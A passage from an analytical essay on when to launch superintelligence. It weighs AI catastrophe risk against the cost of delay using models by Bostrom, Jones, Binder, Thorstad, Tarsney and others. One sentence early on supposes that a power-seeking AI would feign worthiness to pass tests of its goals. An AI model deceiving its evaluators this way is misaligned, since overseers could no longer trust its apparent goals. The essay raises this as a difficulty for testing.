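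0.1 × (1 − 0.3) − 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02

as the benefit. Waiting is then worthwhile if it loses less than 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 percent, of the value of success. This is almost exactly the limit for someone who thinks misaligned AI worthless and expects the wait to cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent.

Patience is even more useful to someone who plans to hand over control deliberately. If each new design has an independent 30 percent chance of being worthy, handing over to the first one has a 70 percent chance of failing. If developers could test ten designs before choosing, the chance that at least one was worthy would be about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

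That requires a reliable test, which nobody has. Asking the machine is not enough, because systems that learn from human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of being conscious, and would claim to be conscious 95 percent of the time if it were and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the claim should then raise the probability only to about 31 percent. Testing an AI's goals has an additional problem, because an unworthy AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to appear worthy.

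Christiano considers what makes a good successor one of the most important questions in moral philosophy, partly because the answer could offer a fallback if alignment proved too hard. He discusses a possible test based on the golden rule, under which we would favor handing control to a civilization that would do the same for others in our position. Applying this test would require a way to learn what that civilization would really do once it had power.

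A mistaken handover would probably be permanent, but people who wait ten years can still hand over power afterwards. The main exception is a pause that never ends, which would be especially bad for a successionist because no successor would ever arrive. She therefore has reason to support a pause that expires on a fixed date, with research on consciousness and AI goals in the meantime, and to oppose an open-ended ban.

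## The view that the interests of people now alive should decide

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers which level of AI risk is best for people alive today. He counts only how long and how well they can expect to live, leaving out future generations, aliens and anthropic reasoning. His calculations often favor accepting a large risk of catastrophe, but other calculations that also make no claims about the cosmos favor strong caution.

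### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching now increases life expectancy when

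(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infectious diseases.

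Failure might also be better or worse than immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment. A commenter on the online version of his paper worries that AI could instead leave many people in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to lives as long as those success would bring, and as bad as those would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 65 percent.

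### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while everyone faces a constant yearly chance of dying from other causes. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

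Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. At first, safety work lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while deaths from other causes lower a person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 2.0 points a year. Because these rates are almost equal, the best wait is only eight months, after which the launch risk is about 19 percent.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching early. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. If it falls by 90 percent a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by 1 percent a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

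Bostrom then adds three complications. A discount rate of 3 percent a year makes distant centuries count for less, which favors waiting. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good favors haste. Diminishing returns also favor waiting, because each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. Most people's preferences seem to work this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

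The table below shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. The second column, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching.

| Version of the model | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
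| With 3% discounting | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and life twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With all of these and diminishing returns | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97 percent figure is therefore sensitive to the assumptions, since an ordinary discount rate alone reduces it to 44 percent. The waiting times change less, but launching after them is very dangerous. In the last row, someone who starts with a risk of 50 or 80 percent should launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 percent.

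The model also overstates how quickly people die during a short wait. An average of 40 more years of life implies a death rate of 2.5 percent a year if the rate never changes, but real death rates are low for most of life and high near the end. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the best wait starting from a risk of 20 percent is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

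The same correction matters in the earlier example, where waiting cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent and was worthwhile if the delay lost less than 2.2 percent of the value of success. For people now alive, deaths during the wait would cause that loss in about 11 months at Bostrom's rate, or nearly three years at the actual rate.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may progress fastest once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects them to solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow again within a year or two.

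In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away. The risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until the system exists. It then falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, by 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 3.6 months, and launching then carries a risk of about 8 percent.

If people could also speed up development, the best policy in the model would be to build the system as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be higher, at about 10 percent, but the launch would come four years earlier. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly towards a capable system and then being ready to slow down before deploying it.

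The rates of safety progress in this scenario are assumptions. The plan also requires developers to stop at the right moment, which competition could prevent. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. That lead might allow a pause of 3.6 months, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably require rivals to cooperate.

Reliable tests would make a late pause more useful. Bostrom considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can run tests on it, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly, but the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

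Better medicine could justify a longer pause. If treatments for aging had already reduced death rates to the level expected after superintelligence, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.1 years. Several commenters therefore thought Bostrom should have given more attention to longevity research and to preserving people's brains after death. He agreed that progress in either would favor waiting longer, but noted that very few people choose preservation and that longevity research has been slow.

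The best launch date also varies between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving them priority shortens the wait. Someone who thinks that a life of about 70 years is complete would wait longer, because extra centuries would add little and an early launch might deprive young people of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people often place a high value on living longer. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

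### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he said that 97 percent is only the level of risk at which launching stops increasing life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He had also planned to analyze the impersonal view, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

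He also doesn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, and that it is useful to study each part separately. But the paper states without qualification that risky surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence, and critics objected that the comparison holds only if future generations don't count.

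Jan Kulveit argued in the first comment that the calculation omits much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel. This seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it does not cover people's wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom said belonged in the analysis he had postponed.

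Living people who cared moderately about humanity's future could choose much more caution without adopting an impersonal view. One reader reprogrammed the model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 to 6 percent.

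The evidence about how much they care is mixed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström predicts that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. A commenter who defended Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. That survey doesn't show that people would accept the gamble, since a person can think extinction no worse than other enormous disasters and still refuse to risk it for a longer life.

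Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the comparison with surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice separately from who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't give developers permission to act on the result. Häggström fears they will do so anyway. Bostrom states that he is only exploring one perspective, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause".

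Another commenter imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The simplest model assigns this the same value as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer them to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to outcomes this unequal. Both points are reasons not to rank policies by average life expectancy alone.

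### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his model, an AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides how long to run it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that in the simplest version, people would run the AI for about 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

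This tolerance comes from logarithmic utility, an assumption under which every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, however rich people already are. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains the stopping rule. Society should turn the AI off when

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ annual risk,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Here the right side is 10 percent ÷ 1 percent, or 10. Under logarithmic utility, the value of life rises slowly with wealth. A 50-fold increase in consumption adds only about 4, so a society that starts at 6 takes 40 years to reach 10.

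Jones finds that society is much more cautious when the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2 or more. People who are already comfortable then gain little from more goods but would still lose everything by dying. With a coefficient of 2 and the same starting point, the value of life reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. Society turns the AI off at that point, after about four and a half years and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

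Medical benefits reverse this result. Even with a coefficient of 3, people in Jones's model would accept a risk of around 25 percent if AI cut death rates in half. Someone concerned only with her own survival considers death from cancer as bad as death from AI, so she looks at her total risk of death. High risk tolerance can therefore come from logarithmic utility or large medical benefits, but strongly risk-averse people would not accept a high risk for more consumption alone.

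### Caution without a cosmic premise

Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom cites, measures success by whether humanity survives to reach its potential. It ignores the lifespans of individuals and makes no assumption about how large humanity's potential is. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

h ÷ (h + r),

where h is the annual chance that another disaster ends humanity and r is again the rate of safety progress.

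This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's, but it replaces the chance that a person dies during the year with the much smaller chance that humanity does. The table applies both formulas to a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year:

| What people want to preserve | Annual chance of losing it while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
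| Individual lives, at the current death rate | 0.8% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| A government that fears destruction in a war | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The recommended risk at launch ranges from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent, even if we assume nothing about aliens or distant galaxies. Most of the difference comes from whether the goal is to save as many living people as possible or to keep humanity going.

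The third row shows a danger that Binder identifies. Suppose a new safety technique cut the risk from 15 to 5 percent. The government would then launch immediately to protect itself, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent. Sharing safety techniques could therefore increase the danger if it encouraged a frightened government to launch too soon.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard government cost-benefit analysis, which values reductions in citizens' risk of death, already justifies far more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even without counting future generations. They think democratic governments could not follow an argument based on the far future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

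Standard US cost-benefit analysis values preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly 330 million Americans would be worth about $3.3 trillion. Lowering the risk by a full percentage point would be worth about $33 trillion, or roughly a year's national income. If AI offered mainly economic growth, a government could justify spending a great deal on safety, and giving up some growth, for a fairly small reduction in risk.

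The calculation supports less caution if superintelligence would soon end aging and disease. At the current death rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify waiting little more than a year, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's 2003 argument about settling space.

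## The view that cosmic numbers cannot guide a choice

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years comes from letting the far future outweigh everything else. Critics give several reasons not to do this. Humanity may never become safe enough to have a long future, and people may be unable to predict how their choices would affect one. Their chance of affecting it may also be too small to act on. And if the universe is infinite, adding up its value may make no sense.

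### Whether the danger ever ends

A civilization that survives this century must also survive every later one. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much this matters. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

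If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, the sum rises to 0.82 ÷ 0.2 = 4.1, a gain of only a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk entirely would add just one century.

If the risk were 2 percent in every century, the future would be worth 49 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would again add 0.1. Cutting this century's risk by a full percentage point would add 0.5 centuries, compared with 0.05 when the continuing risk is 20 percent. If the risk never falls, then, a higher level makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, although people often cite a high level of risk as a reason to work on reducing it.

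The pattern is the same if later centuries are worth more than this one. The value of a century might grow with the cube of time while humanity spreads through space. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk stays at 20 percent per century, and about 75 million times as much if it stays at 0.2 percent.

High risk today is therefore compatible with a vast expected future only if the risk soon falls sharply. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows how many centuries people would gain by cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, if the 20 percent risk lasted for a limited time:

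| Risk per century afterwards | 2 centuries of danger | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none of them convincing:

- **Humanity may become wiser.** He thinks the trends are much too weak. A united world would care about everyone's safety, for example, but India and China each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. Unity would raise their stake in preventing extinction less than sevenfold.
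- **Richer societies may spend more on safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has built an economic model in which they do. It treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the danger probably comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it.
- **Humanity may settle other planets.** This would help mainly against natural disasters, and Ord puts the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000.

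He leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that the case for prioritizing the far future depends on the risk falling soon, but he finds this plausible, especially because of AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent wars, pandemics and the launch of more dangerous systems. Even a small chance of this matters, because someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the best case in the table, where the gain is 160 centuries, should value the same cut in risk at 16 centuries or more.

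The future also doesn't have to be astronomically large to justify a pause in AI development. In the earlier formula for the delay cost, success is worth L to people alive now and V through the more distant future. A ten-year pause would lose about 8 percent of L, because roughly that share of people would die during it. If it lost almost none of V, the overall delay cost would be 8L ÷ (L + V) percent. A pause that cut AI risk from 10 to 8 percent would be worthwhile if that cost were below 2.2 percent, which only requires V to be more than about 2.7 times L.

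If the risk stayed at 1 percent a century, V would probably be large enough, because the future would last about 10,000 years on average, several times longer than the 1,400 years that people now alive might live after a successful launch. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, V would probably be too small, because the future would last only four or five centuries on average, and people now alive could live through most of it.

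A continuing risk of extinction weakens almost every cosmic argument, including those for haste. Even if the risk were only 0.01 percent a century, humanity would have less than 1 chance in 10⁸⁶ of surviving for 200 million years, the earliest that Hanson expects us to meet aliens. Humanity therefore has no reason to hurry for the sake of territory it would almost certainly not survive to claim.

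### Whether anyone can predict so far ahead

Political and economic experts often forecast poorly even a few years ahead, and their accuracy falls as they look further. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how quickly our influence on the future might fade. He considers a philanthropist with $1 million, who could either save about 333 lives through a public health program or spend it on reducing extinction risk.

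His estimate of the second option's effect is deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. The philanthropist can buy about two trillionths of that labor, which raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Later events could cancel even this effect. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the money had saved, or a new civilization, from Earth or elsewhere, might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a yearly rate h, the chance that none has happened after t years is

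e^(−ht).

In one version of the model, humanity starts settling other stars in 1,000 years and spreads at a tenth of light speed, with an average of 300 million people around each star. In the other, it stays on Earth at about its present size. The table shows the expected benefit of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the benefit of the health program:

| Yearly rate of canceling events | With space settlement | Without it |
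|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The second column rises steeply because a civilization that lasts ten times as long can reach about 1,000 times as many stars and use them for ten times as long. Reducing extinction risk is the better option if the rate of canceling events is below about 1.3 percent a century with settlement, or about 1 in 800,000 a century without it. The lower rate seems very hard for a civilization on one planet to achieve.

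Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of settlement below 1 in 1,000. He sets the same minimum for the chance that, if settlement happens, the yearly rate is 1 in a million or lower. These two small chances alone make reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as good as the health program. Adding a 1 in a million chance that computers around each star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy people raises the figure to about 160 billion times.

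Nearly all of that last figure comes from a scenario with a probability of 10⁻¹², in which the money still has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future holds if people simply maximize expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. With more optimistic estimates, the probabilities could be much larger.

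A government that can pause AI development has far more influence than this philanthropist. A pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 8 percent raises the chance of survival by 0.02, a trillion times as much as the $1 million does. If that gain lasted through the thousand years before the model starts counting benefits, the pause would do as much good as saving about 4 billion lives, even in the table's least favorable row, which assumes no settlement. Fading influence is therefore a much stronger objection to small donations than to major decisions about AI.

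The objection is also stronger against some goals than others. Laws and values are easier to reverse than extinction, so Tarsney suspects that efforts to improve them have shorter-lived effects than efforts to prevent extinction. This counts against MacAskill's view that improving the future matters more than surviving to see it, unless advanced AI could make a society's values permanent. Arguments about losing territory to aliens depend on effects that last hundreds of millions of years, whereas Tarsney finds some reason to focus on the next thousands or millions of years.

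### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, asks whether people should ever act on such small probabilities. He defines fanaticism as the claim that for any guaranteed benefit, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite benefit is great enough that having that probability of getting it is better than the guaranteed benefit.

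In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which is certain to save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a donor who maximizes expected value and adds up the value of lives should fund the research and let someone die.

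Many people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. He also considers the objection that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to succeed. He replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and some of their gambles will succeed.

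In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, which they call recklessness. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. She accepts, and he keeps offering tickets that multiply the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks good. After 700 exchanges, her ticket still has about a 50 percent chance of working, but after 50,000 it would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working.

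There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas consider all of them unattractive:

- Accept every exchange, and give up a certain benefit for almost no chance of anything.
- Refuse at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny increase in risk. They call this timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Timidity is the natural choice for someone who distrusts cosmic numbers. One way to justify it is to claim that value levels off as the number of good lives grows. But then what we should do may depend on people we can't affect. Suppose a world with N billion good lives is worth N ÷ (N + 10). One policy would certainly add 1 billion good lives, and another has a 5 percent chance of adding 100 billion. If nobody else ever lived, the certain policy would be better, with a value of about 0.09 compared with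 an expected value of about 0.05 for the gamble. If another 1,000 billion people had already lived good lives, the gamble would be more than four times as good as the certain policy. Before choosing, a government would need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt, or on planets it could never reach.

Another option is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* explains that this would protect people from strangers who promise enormous rewards but have almost no chance of delivering them. But Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter most to someone who discounts small probabilities.

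Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. A person who followed such a theory would give up all the galaxies humanity could settle for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an endless future.

The case for caution about AI mostly doesn't require fanaticism. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of failure by two percentage points, and humanity would have a 10 percent chance of settling space if it survived. The pause would have a 1 in 500 chance of securing that future, and people take precautions against much less likely events when they put on a seat belt. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can find a principled line between sensible precautions and fanaticism, but acting on a 1 in 500 chance is clearly sensible.

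Arguments that combine several conjectures are more vulnerable. Someone might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of three claims: that black holes create universes, that those universes inherit their parents' constants, and that civilizations can make black holes for this purpose. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 1 in a billion, before she considers whether her choice would make any difference.

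### Views that don't add up value

So far, population size has mattered because each extra good life makes the world better by the same amount. Average utilitarianism judges a world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a huge population has no special importance. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that this view behaves almost like one that adds up value when enough other beings exist whom our choices don't affect.

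Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare level of 1. One policy would raise them all to 2, while another would leave them as they are and lead to a trillion more people at 1.5. The last column below adds a background population of 10¹⁶ beings with an average welfare of 1:

| Policy | Change in total welfare | Change in average, no background | Change in average, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
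| Improve existing lives | +10 billion | +1 | +0.000001 |
| Add a trillion people | +1.5 trillion | +0.495 | +0.00005 |

With no background population, improving existing lives raises the average more, however many new people the other policy creates. With the background, adding people raises the average about 50 times as much. Each new person now changes the average by roughly

(w − a) ÷ M,

where w is that person's welfare, a is the background average and M is the size of the background. Adding these changes together gives nearly the same ranking as critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level. Here that level is the background average.

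The size of the background therefore makes the far future important, but the background's average welfare determines whether adding people makes the world better or worse. If that average were 1.6 instead of 1, adding a trillion people at 1.5 would make the world worse. Nobody knows the true average, because it depends on how well animals, and perhaps aliens, live.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is much larger than the present human population. Trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects have been alive at any one time in Earth's recent history. A future of 10³⁵ people would outnumber these, and beyond that point extra people would hardly change the average. But in the example above, such a future would still raise the average by almost 0.5, half a million times as much as improving existing lives would. People who reject simple addition therefore can't assume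 that the far future is unimportant.

### An infinite universe

If the background population is infinite, no finite number of new people can change the average. Totals have a similar problem, because adding another 10³⁵ happy people to infinitely many leaves the total infinite. It then seems to make no difference whether humanity survives.

The natural reply is to compare what changes instead of the totals. If two worlds are identical except that one contains another 10³⁵ happy lives, that one seems better, even though both totals are infinite. Carlsmith considers it a minor problem, compared with the others infinity creates, that finite changes seem not to matter when totals are infinite.

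Some choices might affect infinitely many people, and their total welfare can then depend on the order in which we count them. Suppose a world contains infinitely many people with a welfare of +1 and infinitely many with −1. If we alternate between the two groups, the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1… never rises above 1. If we count two happy people for each unhappy one, the running total of 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1… grows without limit.

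Counting outward from a fixed point in space and time would settle the order, but it would make people's locations morally important, whereas the usual case for caring about the far future assumes that it doesn't matter when someone lives. Carlsmith also cites proofs that no ranking of infinite worlds can satisfy every principle people would want it to.

Infinity also undermines the case for prioritizing the far future. A person who lets tiny chances of enormous benefits decide her actions should care even more about tiny chances of infinite benefits. Carlsmith suggests that she might then try to convert people to whichever religion she thinks is most likely to offer an infinite afterlife.

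These problems affect every argument that adds up value across the universe, whether it favors patience or haste. They affect ordinary charity just as much, so they are no reason to take more risks with AI. Calculations that count only effects on people now alive mostly avoid them, because the number of people is finite. An infinite afterlife would still be a problem for those calculations.

Reasoning from one's own existence creates further problems. Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the self-sampling assumption, partly because SIA avoids the usual doomsday argument. But SIA favors hypotheses with more observers so strongly that anyone who accepts it should be practically certain that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people with exactly their evidence. SIA has no clear implications in such a universe.

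Simulation arguments give a more direct reason to doubt that the future will be vast. Carlsmith argues that either simulated beings of certain kinds don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are probably simulated ourselves. If we are, our descendants are less likely to fill the galaxies, because simulating that future would require enormous computing power. If we aren't, something probably prevents civilizations like ours from running many such simulations. For example, they may never become advanced enough.

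Carlsmith is unsure whether this defeats the case for the far future or only reduces its expected value. A reduction would have to be extreme to change the decision about AI. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure they live in a simulation with no long future, and who would expect 10³⁵ future lives if they didn't, should still expect 10³². That easily satisfies the earlier condition that V be at least 2.7 times L.

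The researcher Ajeya Cotra compares following philosophical arguments to increasingly strange conclusions with riding a "train to crazy town". Critics often complain that people who prioritize the far future have followed such arguments too far. Carlsmith thinks the same reasoning leads further still, to simulations and infinite worlds, so the far future isn't an obvious place to stop. Someone who refuses to follow the reasoning that far has less reason to object when others stop earlier.

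He recommends taking these ideas seriously but acting on them cautiously. One sensible aim is to reach a much wiser civilization that could understand them better. Humanity has to survive to do that, but it doesn't have to hurry. The possibility that we live in a simulation is harder to leave for later, because the wiser people who would deal with it might never exist.

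## Which cosmic claims would change the decision

Suppose that waiting one year before launching a very powerful AI would lower the risk of failure from 10 to 9 percent. If failure would leave nothing of value, waiting is better if the delay loses less than about 1.1 percent of the value of success (0.01 ÷ 0.91). That limit falls to 0.18 percent if failure would leave 84 percent of the value, for example because aliens would use the space. It falls to 0.011 percent if failure would leave 99 percent, as an optimistic successionist might expect.

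A year's delay loses far less to the expansion of space than the lowest of these limits. About 1 part in 5.5 billion of the affectable universe, or 0.00000002 percent, moves out of reach each year. Rivals would raise the loss, but not by enough to matter. If they met humanity in 200 million years, near the early end of the range in Hanson's model, a year's delay would give them about 0.0000015 percent of humanity's territory. MacAskill's estimate is much higher, at a millionth of all accessible resources per year, but that is still about a hundredth of the lowest limit.

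Rivals would have to reach us within about 270 years to change the choice if failure left nothing, or within about 27,000 years if failure left 99 percent of the value.

### When only people now alive count

About 62 million people, or 0.75 percent of humanity, die each year. For someone who cares only about people now alive and expects a successful superintelligence to end aging and disease, those deaths are roughly the loss from a year's delay. That loss is below the 1.1 percent limit, so waiting is better. If the year lowered the risk only to 9.5 percent, the limit would be 0.55 percent and launching would be better. The two choices are equally good when the risk falls by about 0.68 percentage points.

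A rough count of lives gives the same answers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Lowering it by a full point would therefore save over 80 million, more than the 62 million people who would die during the year, while lowering it by half a point would save only about 41 million.

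This count leaves out several things. If a successful superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the year's delay would lose about 31 million lives, and a safety gain of half a percentage point would justify the delay. Illness and poverty during the wait are a reason to launch sooner, because a successful AI might relieve them for people who would survive the year anyway. Living people's hopes for their children and for humanity are a reason to wait.

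At the 2.5 percent yearly death rate in Bostrom's timing model, waiting a year would have to lower the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Other disasters and bad pauses

On an impersonal view, the chance of another catastrophe during the wait matters far more than receding galaxies. An annual chance of 0.1 percent is within the range of the earlier estimates. If such a catastrophe and a failed AI transition would both leave nothing, waiting is clearly better, because 0.1 percent is well below 1.1 percent.

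Aliens make no difference to this comparison if they would use the space equally well after either disaster. They reduce the harm from an AI failure and the harm from a pandemic by the same proportion, so the fallback value cancels out. Waiting is then better when

r₀ − r₁ > h(1 − r₁),

where h is the chance of another catastrophe during the wait. A machine successor is different, because a pandemic that ended civilization before anyone built the machine would leave no successor. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, launching becomes better once the successor's expected value is above about 90 percent of success.

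A pause could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push development into secret military programs, with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. If a year's pause raised the risk from 10 to 11 percent, launching without the pause would be better on any view that ranks success above failure. A vast future would then be a reason to hurry, since it would make the extra risk more harmful.

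The possibility that a pause never ends can be equally decisive. Bostrom describes how each generation of leaders might postpone the launch again, without anyone intending a permanent pause, if those leaders were always healthy enough to benefit from waiting. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries more about a single international body that controls the timing. If a year's pause had a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent, and a future without superintelligence were worth a tenth as much as success, the expected loss would be 1.8 percent of the value of success.

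The table collects these cases. The risk falls from 10 to 9 percent except where the first column gives another figure.

| Case | Loss from waiting one year | Largest loss worth accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space expands, no rivals, failure leaves nothing | 0.00000002% | 1.1% | Wait |
| Rivals arrive in 200 million years, failure leaves nothing | 0.0000015% | 1.1% | Wait |
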